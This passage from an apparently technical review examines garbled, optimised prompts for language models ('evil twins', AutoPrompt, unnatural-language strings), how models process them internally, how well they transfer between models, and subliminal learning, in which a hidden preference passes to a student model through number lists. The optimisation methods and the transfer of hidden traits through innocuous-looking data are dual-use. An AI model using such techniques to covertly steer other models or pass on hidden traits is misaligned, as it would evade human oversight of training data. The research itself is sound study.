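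The last two tokens make a sensible start to a sentence, and "starred" is naturally followed by "in" and the name of a show or film. The show's title presumably comes from "lion". "Ballet" suggests a stage, and "Birmingham" may suggest a British one, which would fit the West End, London's theatre district. Someone who knows the continuation can see these connections, but few people would predict the continuation from the prompt.

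When Rakotonirina and colleagues replaced "ballet" with "mediated", the continuation became "in the film, which was released in the United States in 2005." The grammar is the same because "starred" is still at the end of the prompt. The stage show has become a film, as one would expect without "ballet". The year 2005 now appears, although it had no visible effect on the original continuation, and the lion no longer appears, even though "lion" is still in the prompt. A token's effect therefore depends on the other tokens in the prompt.

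Other replacements changed the output in similarly understandable ways. One prompt contained "Catholics" and ended in "survived many factions", and the model continued it with "including the Roman Catholic Church." Without "Catholics", the model wrote "and are still in use." But a word that looks important can be filler. Another prompt contained "1870" and "Japanese" and ended in "dance art", and the model continued it with "form that was popular in the late 19th century." Replacing "Japanese" with "rick" did not change the continuation. Rakotonirina and colleagues chose these examples at random from replacements with strong effects or none, so the examples are probably not just the most striking cases.

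The prompts are more than collections of keywords, however, because the order of their tokens matters a great deal. Shuffling all the tokens in a prompt for Pythia-6.9B produced a continuation whose overlap with the original one averaged 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping the last token in place raised the average only to 0.06.

Some of the damage comes from breaking up multi-token words, and some may come from disrupting local word order. Rakotonirina and colleagues looked at neighbouring tokens in the prompts that also occur together, in either order, in the Pile, Pythia's training data. In 61.5% of cases, the prompt used the more common order, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The search seems to preserve some natural order between neighbours, though not enough for a reader to notice.

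### Influence scores

In 2025, Melamed and colleagues measured how much each token affects the whole range of answers. For a prompt p, the influence of its token number i is

sᵢ = KL( answers to p ‖ answers to p without token i )

For example, a score of 3 means that removing the token makes a typical answer about 20 times less probable. The table lists the three highest scores for three natural prompts and their optimised counterparts. The first two pairs come from the story model with a whole-word vocabulary, and the last comes from Pythia-1.4B.

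| Subject of the prompts | Highest scores, natural | Highest scores, optimised |
|---|---|---|
| Tom playing in the grass | full stop 14.80, "Tom" 7.65, "played" 2.13 | full stop 16.23, "Bee" 2.75, "dancers" 0.74 |
| Bob and his printed picture | full stop 17.82, "Bob" 1.07, "picture" 0.94 | "!" 14.04, "Timothy" 2.55, "Pete" 0.70 |
| A web address for a site about books | full stop 4.00, "Construct" 2.04, "book" 1.74 | "?)." 3.68, "URL" 2.65, ":\*\*" 0.77 |

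The closing punctuation has the highest score in all six prompts. Removing the full stop from the optimised prompt about Tom makes a typical answer about 11 million times less probable, while removing "dancers" only halves its probability. But the punctuation probably gives the model little information about the topic. Without it, the model would predict more of the current sentence, so any answer that begins a new sentence becomes very improbable, whatever its topic. The search also found other marks that end the sentence, such as the exclamation mark in the prompt about Bob.

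The lower scores are more informative about content. In the prompt for a web address, "URL" and the formatting code after it come second and third, which supports the idea that this odd fragment is meaningful. The optimised prompt about Tom still contains "Tom", but the name isn't among its top three, so a word can survive from the original, or reappear by chance, without having much effect.

Across the 17 open models that Melamed and colleagues tested, one token usually had far more influence than the others, in both natural and optimised prompts. In models without chat training, that token was most often punctuation. Nouns were the largest group among the less influential tokens.

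An earlier experiment seems to contradict the idea that some tokens hardly matter. In their work on the string about star formation, Melamed and colleagues replaced each of the first six tokens of a prompt with a placeholder for unknown text. The replacements generally changed the answers more for optimised prompts than for natural ones, and with Pythia, Vicuna and another small model, Phi-2, very few tokens had no effect. The researchers had expected a few tokens to be important and the model to ignore many others.

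The results are compatible because the experiments use different standards. Rakotonirina and colleagues call a token removable if the model still writes the same continuation, whereas KL divergence also measures smaller shifts in probability. If removing a token lowers a continuation's probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the model may still write it, but the divergence is above zero. The placeholder itself could also shift the probabilities, since it is unusual in the middle of a sentence.

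### Keywords from the original text

*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of unreadable text. A program shuffles the words of a passage, inserts exclamation marks, then replaces tokens to make two models as likely as possible to translate the string back into the original. A sentence about Carly, who collected seven starfish and a seastar, became a string beginning "Each and : algebra dinner! absolutely 7 do)". The string keeps most of the original words and numbers, surrounded by pieces of code and unrelated words.

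To see which tokens the model uses, Duan and colleagues removed them one at a time:

importance of xᵢ = ‖ h(x) − h(x without xᵢ) ‖

Here h is the list of numbers in the model's last layer at the final position, which the model uses to predict the next token, and the bars stand for straight-line distance. Duan and colleagues applied this measure to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, using passages from simple arithmetic problems. Most of the words from the original passage ranked high in importance and most of the added tokens ranked low, so the model seems to rely on the original words and largely ignore the rest. When they excluded the original words from the search, the resulting strings worked much less well.

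They then tested whether keywords alone would be enough by keeping only the most influential 30%, 50% or 70% of the tokens in each readable passage and asking the model the arithmetic question. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered at most 12% correctly, compared with 50% for the unreadable strings. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the strings contain more than keywords, because the shortened passages often lack information that the answer needs. In the example about Carly, even the longest of them had lost the number of the seastar's arms. A fairer comparison is with the search's starting strings, which contain all the words in random order. Models did worse on those too, so the search must add something useful to the original words.

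Duan and colleagues suggest that the model internally puts the keywords back in order once it processes a question about them. They compared its internal states for an unreadable passage and the readable original as they added the question one token at a time. The states became more similar, especially when words related to the question appeared.

However, this is weak evidence of reordering. Models of this kind read from left to right, so a later question can't change the states at earlier tokens. The change must be in the states at the new tokens, and adding the same question to two passages would probably make those states more alike anyway. Repeating the comparison with an unrelated passage before the question would show how much of the effect comes from the shared question.

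Duan and colleagues used the model's output layer to translate its intermediate states into words. With its noise removed, one string about a man selling geckos reads "twice geckos year before last sold Brandon He". The translation reads "brandon He sold he 86 sold twice sold twice sold last twice year sold". It restores "He sold", but the sentence as a whole is still scrambled. Some of the restored order may also come from ordinary prediction, since intermediate states often contain a guess at the next word, and "sold" is a good guess after "He" in a passage about sales.

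They also trained a simple program to read the grammatical structure of normal sentences from the model's states, then applied it to an unreadable string about a company launching a new kind of packaging. Part of the diagram it produced sensibly connected the company, the launch and the packaging. But this is only one example, and the program produces a diagram for any input.

### Activity inside the model

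Two prompts can produce the same output through different internal activity. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni studied this in *Unnatural language processing* (2023), using two small open models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, and factual questions such as which continent a place is in. They compared human-written prompts, five-token prompts from AutoPrompt, and soft prompts (freely adjusted embeddings).

For the continent question, following the place name with "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" worked better than following it with "belongs to the continent of". Across all the tasks, OPT-1.3b gave the right answer 28.8% of the time with human prompts, 46.1% with AutoPrompt's and 58.0% with soft prompts. The human prompts had a perplexity of about 400 and AutoPrompt's about 30,000. The human prompts were at a disadvantage in accuracy because the other two kinds were tuned on up to 1,000 facts per task.

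Kervadec and colleagues then recorded which units (individual numbers in the middle of a layer) each prompt activated, and calculated

overlap = units active for both prompts / units active for at least one

On a scale of 0 to 100, overlaps were between 33 and 66 for prompts of the same kind and between 13 and 26 for prompts of different kinds. The difference is smaller than these numbers suggest. If two prompts each activate 100 units and share 40 of them, they activate 160 distinct units in total, so their overlap is 40/160, or 25. Prompts of different kinds may therefore still share up to about two fifths of their active units.

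A simple classifier could also use the activity in any layer to tell the kinds of prompt apart. Kervadec and colleagues trained it on some tasks and tested it on others, so it couldn't succeed just by recognising words specific to one task, such as words about continents. It needed very few units, which suggests that some units respond to machine-made prompts in general.

To find out what such units do, they selected those typical of only one kind of prompt and looked for the Wikipedia tokens that activated them most. In OPT-350m, the units for human prompts responded to words such as "why", "does" and "noticed", and the units for AutoPrompt's prompts responded to programming terms such as "handler" and "iterator". But only four units in each model were typical of AutoPrompt's prompts. In the larger model, these four also responded to many ordinary words, including "early", "complex" and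 "delay".

Kervadec and colleagues suggest that the models have by chance developed "a distinct pathway to process unnatural language". The pathway would have to come from training, because AutoPrompt scored 0% in nearly every case on copies of the larger model with random weights. They acknowledge they can't explain why the pathway would lead to correct answers.

In 2025, Melamed and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, or probes, to distinguish optimised prompts from natural ones. They used newer models of up to three billion parameters and recorded the activity at the last token. For each dimension j of a layer, they calculated

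Δⱼ = average of dimension j over natural prompts − average over optimised prompts

and gave the probe only the dimensions with the largest differences. It was highly accurate even with a few of them. As a check, they had probes distinguish one set of natural prompts from another, which worked about as badly as guessing, as it should. But probes also did little better than guessing at telling natural prompts from randomly generated ones. This is puzzling, because random strings should be at least as easy to spot as optimised ones. If the result holds, the probes do not detect unnatural text in general.

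A detectable difference isn't necessarily one the model uses, so Melamed and colleagues set the most distinctive dimensions to zero and measured how much the ten most probable next tokens changed. They expected a larger change for optimised prompts, which earlier work had found more sensitive to token changes. Zeroing these dimensions changed the predictions more than zeroing random ones, but in most layers the effect was about the same for natural and optimised prompts.

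One possible reason is that a dimension can distinguish the two groups and still be important to both. Suppose a dimension averages 10 for natural prompts and 7 for optimised ones. The difference of 3 makes it useful to the probe, but setting it to zero removes a large value in both cases. Such dimensions are likely to be chosen because the formula for Δⱼ doesn't adjust for how large a dimension's values usually are. The experiment therefore can't rule out a smaller set of dimensions that only optimised prompts need, but it provides no evidence of one.

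The last experiment in this series compared the predictions that a natural prompt and its optimised counterpart would produce if the model stopped at each layer. In models trained to follow instructions, the predictions were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle and converged sharply in the last few. Models without that training showed larger differences in the early layers. The final agreement is expected because Melamed and colleagues kept only optimised prompts whose output was close to the original's. More interestingly, the predictions converge only in the last few layers, so the model reaches similar predictions through rather different intermediate states.

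### A separate pathway or ordinary processing

Kervadec and colleagues interpreted these results as a sign that unnatural text activates its own pathway in the model. Alternatively, the model may process garbled prompts as it does any other text, relying mostly on the keywords and the ending. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni moved towards this second view in later work with Rakotonirina, which concludes that such prompts "emerge naturally from the way LMs process linguistic inputs in general".

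The main evidence for ordinary processing comes from treating natural prompts in the same way. Rakotonirina and colleagues applied their pruning program to the original Wikipedia passages, which were about 39 tokens long. It could shorten more than 99% of them and removed 57% of the tokens on average without changing the continuation. One passage ended with the words "adventure book", attempted the first", and the model continued it with "ascent of the north face of Mount Everest." After pruning and a replacement, only this was left of the ending:

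> … adventure regression first

The continuation did not change. These three words look much like the product of a search, with a keyword, a filler and a last word that leads into the continuation. The last token also mattered most in the natural passages, and shuffling the tokens destroyed the effect just as thoroughly, with an average overlap of 0.02.

The comparison is imperfect because long passages contain more that a model can do without, especially when the continuation is only about eight tokens long and depends mainly on the last few words. But it shows that a model can treat readable text as a handful of keywords. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) reports a practical version of this result, in which removing tokens from natural prompts with worked examples can improve a model's performance. The shortened prompts often did better than those from RLPrompt, which searches for prompts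 by trial and error.

The main evidence that optimised prompts use a separate pathway is that they produce different internal activity from ordinary text. This is hard to interpret, because any two kinds of text with different words should activate different units. A classifier could presumably also use internal activity to tell French from English, or a shopping list from a novel. Optimised prompts contain far more rare tokens than ordinary text, which alone could explain much of the difference.

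The case for a separate pathway would be stronger if some units were essential for optimised prompts but not for natural ones. Melamed and colleagues came closest to testing this with their intervention, and they found no such units. Another useful test would be to measure which units heavily pruned natural passages activate. If these are the same units that optimised prompts activate, the supposed pathway is just how the model handles text with most of its grammar missing. Any separation may also shrink as models grow, since Kervadec and colleagues found that the overlap between kinds of prompt tended to be higher in the larger of their two models.

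Ordinary processing therefore seems the better explanation for now, but it is incomplete, because nobody can yet predict which string of keywords and fillers will work. Even in the *Lion King* prompt, it is not obvious why removing "ballet" cancels the effect of "lion".

### Do small changes break these prompts?

An unreadable prompt should still work after most random changes if it relies on non-robust features, but not if it relies on a bug. The evidence is mixed, partly because experimenters define damage differently.

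Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts*, tested AutoPrompt on RoBERTa with an inference task. Shuffling the prompt's tokens lowered accuracy from 68.3% to 54.2%, while shuffling a hand-written prompt lowered it only from 95.1% to 92.7%. These drops are hard to compare. The hand-written prompt was just three punctuation marks placed around the sentences, so shuffling could do little damage. Ishibashi and colleagues had also trained the whole model to use it, whereas AutoPrompt changes only the prompt. Deleting tokens at random lowered accuracy with both kinds of prompt.

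In their work on the string about stars, Melamed and colleagues shuffled each natural prompt and its optimised counterpart and measured how much the answers changed. The table shows how often the natural prompt was the more sensitive of the two. Where a model has two figures, one is for searches that started from arbitrary tokens (the lower for Gemma, the higher for Vicuna) and the other is for searches that started from GPT-4's suggestion.

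| Model | Natural prompt more sensitive to order |
|---|---|
| Pythia (seven sizes) | 100% |
| Phi-2 | 97% |
| Gemma 2B | 63% and 84% |
| Vicuna 7B | 52% and 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 25% |

So optimised prompts are not generally more sensitive to word order than natural ones. With Pythia they are less sensitive. Shuffling does ruin optimised prompts when they are judged by whether the model gives the exact continuation, but it ruins natural prompts too.

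Changes to single tokens, however, affect optimised prompts more than natural ones. Natural passages can lose more than half of their tokens, while many ten-token optimised prompts can't lose any, and the placeholder experiment found the same difference in sensitivity. Some of this difference is due to length. The search packs everything the prompt needs into a few tokens, and a telegram would be equally easy to spoil. A fair test would shorten natural prompts to ten tokens before changing them.

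Small changes therefore do break many of these prompts, as predicted, but this doesn't show that the prompts work through bugs. When a change does break a prompt, the new output often still fits the remaining tokens. One prompt containing "Cemetery", "century" and "coffin" led to a sentence about a pagan burial ground. When "century" was replaced with "losing", the model still wrote about a burial, but now a family was burying something in its own plot.

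## Do unreadable prompts carry features that other models can use?

If unreadable prompts work through features of language, they should also work on models that weren't used to find them, and a model trained on them should learn something it can use on readable text. Researchers have found both effects, but most of the prompts in their experiments still contain readable words, which any model could use.

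### Evil twins of readable prompts

In *Prompts have evil twins*, the source of the string about star formation, Melamed and colleagues call a garbled prompt an "evil twin" if it produces much the same answers as a readable one. For each of 100 requests from a collection of instructions, they searched for the prompt that made 100 of Vicuna's answers to that request most probable. The table shows how often each kind of search found a prompt closer to the original, by KL divergence, than GPT-4's readable suggestion, and how often it found one closer than GCG did when starting from such a suggestion.

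| Search | Closer than GPT-4's suggestion | Closer than GCG from a suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| GCG from arbitrary tokens | 54% | 10% |
| GCG from a suggestion | 92% | – |
| The same, with a fluency penalty | 81% | 30% |
| The same, with English tokens only | 94% | 56% |

The fluency penalty made the prompts somewhat more natural but moved them away from the original. (The printed loss adds γ log P(q), which would reward unnatural prompts. Since the prompts became more natural, the plus sign is probably a misprint.) Restricting the prompts to English tokens removed about 15,000 of Vicuna's 32,000 tokens and did no measurable harm, so prompts can work equally well without the Cyrillic letters and accented fragments that appear in the others.

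The placeholder experiment suggested that the odd tokens can still matter in the prompts that contain them, but it showed only their effect on the model used for the search.

### Evil twins on other models

To test transfer, Melamed and colleagues gave 100 prompts found with Vicuna, all from searches that began with GPT-4's suggestions, to other models. GPT-4 then rated each reply from 1 (does not answer the original request at all) to 3 (answers it faithfully). These are the results for some of the models:

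| Model | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B (used in the search) | 7 | 22 | 71 |
| Gemini Pro | 17 | 8 | 75 |
| GPT-3.5 | 31 | 6 | 63 |
| GPT-4 | 31 | 7 | 62 |
| LLaMA-2 Chat 7B | 7 | 28 | 64 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 38 | 8 | 54 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 59 | 5 | 36 |

Vicuna itself got the top rating for only 71 prompts, so Gemini Pro did at least as well with prompts made for another model. Even Claude 3 Haiku's 36 is far above the roughly 1% for Nakkiran's bugs with images. Some low ratings may also be due to caution, since a model that asked what the user meant would presumably get a 1.

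The published prompts suggest a much simpler explanation than shared hidden features, which is that other models can use the readable words left in the prompts. For "How can cities become more eco-friendly?", the garbled prompt still contains "making a city more eco", left over from GPT-4's suggestion. A request to compare two kinds of listening became "priewererve difference between active and regular listeningUP". For a question about the meaning of a religious saying, the search returned GPT-4's readable suggestion unchanged. Most people could answer these prompts too. Melamed and colleagues did not test GPT-4's suggestions on the other models, or the garbled prompts without their odd tokens, so we can't tell from the ratings whether those tokens contributed anything.

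Searches that start from arbitrary tokens have no such leftovers, but they also find words related to the topic. For "When were atomic weapons first used?", one search produced a string that begins with "Cuando", Spanish for "when", and contains "nuclear" and most of the Russian verb for "use", so a reader who knows Spanish and Russian could guess the question.

Melamed and colleagues used such searches to test transfer between seven sizes of Pythia, all trained on the same text in the same order. The table gives the average KL divergence from the original for the smallest and largest models, where lower is better.

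| Prompts found with | Tested on the 70-million-parameter model | Tested on the 6.9-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 70-million-parameter model | 13.3 | 28.5 |
| 6.9-billion-parameter model | 18.0 | 19.7 |

They conclude that prompts transfer very well from larger models to smaller ones and less well in the other direction. Their measure divides a prompt's divergence on the new model by its divergence on the model used in the search. By that measure, transfer from large to small shows no loss (18.0 on the small model against 19.7 on the large one), but divergences are generally lower on the small model. Compared with prompts found on the destination model itself, transferred prompts are worse by 4.7 from large to small and by 8.7 from small to large, so the difference between directions remains but is smaller. The table has no figure for an unrelated prompt, so it is unclear how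 much of a prompt's effect transfers.

### Questions about unreadable passages

Duan and colleagues selected for transfer during the search by requiring the strings to work on both Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. They then gave five other models, including GPT-4o, the strings along with questions in plain English.

The first set of questions is about invented companies and people, so models can't answer from memory. The second is 100 simple arithmetic problems. As a control, Duan and colleagues also tested the shuffled strings that the search starts from.

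| Share of correct answers | Readable | Shuffled, with "!" | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, search models | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Invented facts, other models | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Arithmetic, search models | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Arithmetic, other models | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

On models that took no part in the search, the program's changes recovered about 60% of what shuffling had lost on invented facts and about 45% on arithmetic. So other models can use what the search adds to the jumbled words. This is better evidence than the evil twins, because the shuffled control contains all the original words. Models also don't need chat training to use the strings. Two base models, trained only to predict text, answered 38% and 42% of the arithmetic problems correctly after eight readable examples.

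The search's additions may not be very mysterious. The passage "EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packaging initiative" became a string that keeps "EcoGardens", "launched" and "initiative" but replaces "new" with "nouvelles", French for "new", and "packaging" with "packstoff", German for packaging material. A reader who knows the languages could use these synonyms too. Some of the questions are also easy to answer from the few words that survive. To say which company launched the initiative, a model only has to find the one name in the string that looks like a company.

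Duan and colleagues describe the results of searches that excluded the original words as "significantly sub-optimal", but give no figures. This is probably the most important experiment in their work because it tests whether the strings contain useful features beyond readable keywords. If accuracy had fallen to zero, the unreadable part would contribute little, but if it had fallen by half, the prediction would have passed a difficult test.

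### Training on unreadable instructions

To test the other prediction, which concerns learning, Duan and colleagues used LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers that teaches a base model to behave like a chatbot. GPT-4 first shortened the instructions, which were too long for the search. The program then found an unreadable version of each one, while the answers stayed readable. The researchers trained models with the unreadable instructions and, for comparison, with the shortened readable ones, with random tokens, and with no instructions.

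A judge compared the replies with those of models trained on the readable instructions, so a score of 50% would mean the two did equally well. Llama-3-8B scored 49.78%, Gemma-2-9B 47.13% and Llama-3-70B 52.22%. These scores average 49.71%, as Duan and colleagues report in their abstract, so the 48.82% in their results section is probably an error. By either average, the models did about as well as those trained on readable text.

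On a collection of questions with known answers, the average scores were:

| Training instructions | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 0.557 | 0.605 | 0.760 |
| Unreadable | 0.547 | 0.605 | 0.748 |
| None | 0.516 | 0.582 | 0.631 |
| Random tokens | 0.499 | 0.526 | 0.627 |

Wallace objected, about images, that the labels alone can pass on what a model needs. The row for no instructions lets us check this here. Most of what the two smaller models learned came from the answers alone, which leaves little for any instructions to add. The result is clearer for the largest model, where readable instructions raised the score by 0.129 over having none and unreadable ones raised it by 0.117, about nine tenths as much.

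Keywords can also explain this result. The unreadable instructions contain many of the original words, and the study did not train a model on shuffled instructions for comparison. Gupta and colleagues had already found that RoBERTa learns nearly as well from shuffled sentences as from normal ones, so a model might well learn as much from shuffled instructions as from the unreadable ones. A stricter test, based on the fixed-label image experiment, would use prompts whose surviving words point to the wrong answer, but nobody seems to have tried it.

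Duan and colleagues repeated the training with arithmetic problems, this time testing the models on unreadable problems. Models trained on unreadable problems got 31.8% right, compared with 20.6% after training on readable ones and 14.5% after training on the answers alone. The models trained on unreadable problems may just have learned to ignore this kind of clutter. In general, training on unreadable problems did not work as well as training on readable ones, and Duan and colleagues suspect the problems were too long for the search to convert well.

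### Prompts that work on only one model

A result from July 2026 points the other way. *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (Jin, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied models such as CLIP, which measure how well a picture matches a text. Such a model classifies a picture by comparing it with one or more texts for each class and picking the class that fits best. Jin and colleagues used PEZ, the method that searches between tokens, to find prompts for a small CLIP model from 16 labelled pictures per class, then used the same prompts with a larger CLIP model. Their own method instead picks combinations of readable sentences from a fixed pool.

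| Prompts | Small model (used in the search) | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard phrase with the class name | 55.98% | 71.07% |
| Found by PEZ | 61.09% | 53.02% |
| Sentences chosen from a pool | 70.32% | 78.46% |

The PEZ prompts helped the small model used in the search but lowered the larger one's score by 18 percentage points. A prompt for pictures of pugs begins "hey darby pls violets kissestc" and ends "life behaved pug", with only the last word fixed in advance. The larger model does well with little more than the class name, so the other tokens hurt its performance. Jin and colleagues describe such prompts as "model-specific codes". Searching on one model does not by itself prevent transfer, since the readable sentences also came from a search on the small model and did transfer.

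This result probably differs from the evil twins result partly because the tests were different. If some odd tokens slightly disturb a chatbot that has been asked about cities, its reply will still be about cities, and the judge may still accept it. A small disturbance can make a classifier confuse one breed of dog with another. The searches also had different targets. An evil twin has to reproduce 100 long answers, so the prompt must carry a lot of content, whereas PEZ only had to improve how a few pictures were sorted into known classes.

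Jin and colleagues conclude that prompts transfer better when they stay close to fluent language. Their comparison fits this conclusion but doesn't separate fluency from relevance, because the readable sentences describe the classes and most of the PEZ tokens don't.

### When an effect shows content

Prompts can also be fluent but irrelevant. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had a model write system prompts about style, rituals or personas that had nothing to do with the task. They used a filter to reject any prompt with words from the subject, such as "equation" for mathematics. They kept the prompts that led to the most correct answers, had the model vary them, and repeated this three times.

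With these prompts, Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from 2026, averaged 73.2% over seven sets of questions. It averaged 60.1% with the best of seven standard prompts, which included one that asks for step-by-step reasoning. The advantage was also large for OLMo-3-7B, but two smaller models did no better than with their best standard prompt.

An irrelevant prompt can't contain the answers to medical questions, but it may change accuracy by making the replies longer or by getting the model to put its answer where the marking program looks for it. A change in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a prompt carries content. Better evidence is a reply with details the model could only have got from the prompt, such as a fact about an invented company. The evil twins pass this test too, since only the prompt could have led the model to write about aerating soil.

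A comparison by Batorski and colleagues illustrates the difference. They replaced the irrelevant prompts with gibberish made of digits, punctuation and clusters of consonants, plus just enough English to specify the form of the answer. On hard science questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% with gibberish and 54.4% with the fluent prompts. The fluent text therefore gave no clear benefit, though the scores suggest a test of only 90 questions, so small differences mean little. When the aim was to make the model always choose option A, the fluent prompts succeeded 99.7% of the time and gibberish only 56.7%. But the fluent prompts for this aim were not really irrelevant, because they drew on themes of being first. Only the specific effect, choosing option A, needed a prompt with some related meaning.

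These prompts also transferred badly, although they were fluent. Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 37.8% with an arithmetic prompt found for OLMo-3-7B, compared with 53.2% with prompts found on Qwen itself. Prompts found for medical questions reduced arithmetic scores to 14.2% on OLMo and to 2% or less on two other models, probably because they included an instruction to answer with the letter of an option, which is never the right answer to an arithmetic problem. Fluency is therefore not enough for transfer, which counts against Jin and colleagues' conclusion.

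### Hard-to-read text on 2026 models

Nobody seems to have repeated the evil-twin or Duan experiments on the leading models of 2026. Gradient searches need a model's weights, which companies do not release for their best models, but researchers could still test those models with strings found on open ones. In the closest recent work, *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), models write the unreadable text themselves. The researchers told models to compress documents for another model and to ignore human readers. The instructions invited them to mix languages, choose the densest word from any language, and replace phrases with emoji or mathematical symbols.

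The resulting text had a perplexity of about 110 to 300, depending on the model that measured it, compared with 7 to 15 for the originals. University students answered fewer questions correctly when they read it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy stayed high. However, this comparison used only ten passages with three questions each.

In a larger test, six models read each other's compressed passages and answered 214 multiple-choice questions. They scored between 93% and 97% with the full passages.

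| Writer of the compressed text | Accuracy when the writer reads it | Accuracy of the five other readers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.4% | 86.9% to 93.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 89.3% to 94.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.3% | 79.1% to 84.1% |
| DeepSeek | 78.5% | 77.6% to 88.3% |
| Qwen | 74.3% | 72.0% to 85.5% |
| Kimi | 68.7% | 69.6% to 77.1% |

The choice of writer affected comprehension more than any match between writer and reader did. If the text were a private code, each model should read its own text best. Claude and Gemini did, but Kimi was the worst of the six readers of its own text, and Gemini understood Qwen's text much better than Qwen did. In another test, GPT-5.4 removed about three quarters of each document and Gemini more than 95%, so some writers probably just left out more.

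The models also used more reasoning with Kimi's versions of the passages. DeepSeek used about 2,500 tokens of reasoning per question with these versions, compared with about 470 with the originals. Zhu and colleagues did not test the models without a passage, so some of the correct answers may not depend on it.

Unlike an optimised prompt, this text consists of meaningful words and symbols that a model generated to preserve content. It is terse and mixes several languages, but a patient reader with dictionaries could recover much of it. So it doesn't show that models share non-robust features, but it does show that text with the right content can transfer between current models without being fluent.

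### Learning from numbers

A stricter test of shared hidden features would use data with no relevant words. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, comes close. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a version in which a "teacher" model is told that it is obsessed with cats and then asked to continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes names cats when asked about its favourite animal, although cats never appear in the data it trained on. The effect was reliable with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models.

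Cloud and colleagues found it when teacher and student came from the same starting model, but not between models trained from different random starting values. A simplified calculation shows why a shared start matters. Suppose the student has parameters θ and the teacher θ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that made it love cats. Let J describe how a model's outputs on the lists of numbers change when its parameters change slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes a small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by η JᵀJΔ. The overlap of this movement with Δ is

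Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η ‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. So imitating the teacher on any subject, including numbers, pulls the student towards the teacher's parameters unless the change has no effect on those outputs. A student with a different start has a different J, and the guarantee disappears.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo showed that a shared start is not strictly necessary. They trained many students on numbers from teachers that preferred a certain animal, and counted the students that ended with a stronger preference for it than every control student.

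| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different start and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different start and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

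The gain is the increase, in percentage points, in the probability of naming the animal. Transfer between unrelated models is real, since even 14% is several times the rate expected by chance. But it is weak, and the medians include only students that beat the controls. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text.

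To look for the signal in the numbers, Tang and colleagues also counted how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then made new lists by drawing every number independently at those rates. Students of the same model still acquired between 40% and 92% of the preference in Pythia, and between 5% and 36% in OLMo. Earlier experiments on larger chat models had found that shuffling the numbers across lists removed most of the effect, so the signal seems to take different forms in different models. For Pythia, much of it is a slight excess of certain numbers. People could find this excess by counting, but they would not connect it with bears.

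This is the clearest case of a model learning from a pattern that means nothing to people. But it fits the definition of a non-robust feature badly, because the definition measures usefulness on real data, and there is no reason to think that these numbers appear with bears more often in ordinary text. The link seems to come mostly from the teacher's parameters. It may not be specific to one trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up traits related to the teacher's, in recognisable clusters. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model, but Tang and colleagues also obtained it when they trained all of the model's parameters.

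In another set of experiments, the student wrote ordinary text and trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Students whose starting point differed from the teacher's learned about as well as those that shared it. Although the text never mentioned the animal, the preference could show up in the probabilities, because a teacher that prefers bears gives "bear" a slightly higher probability in many places. Tang and colleagues therefore repeated the training using only the teacher's ten most probable tokens at each position, with all animal names removed. Transfer dropped sharply but did not vanish when teacher and student came from the same model, and almost nothing transferred from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one.
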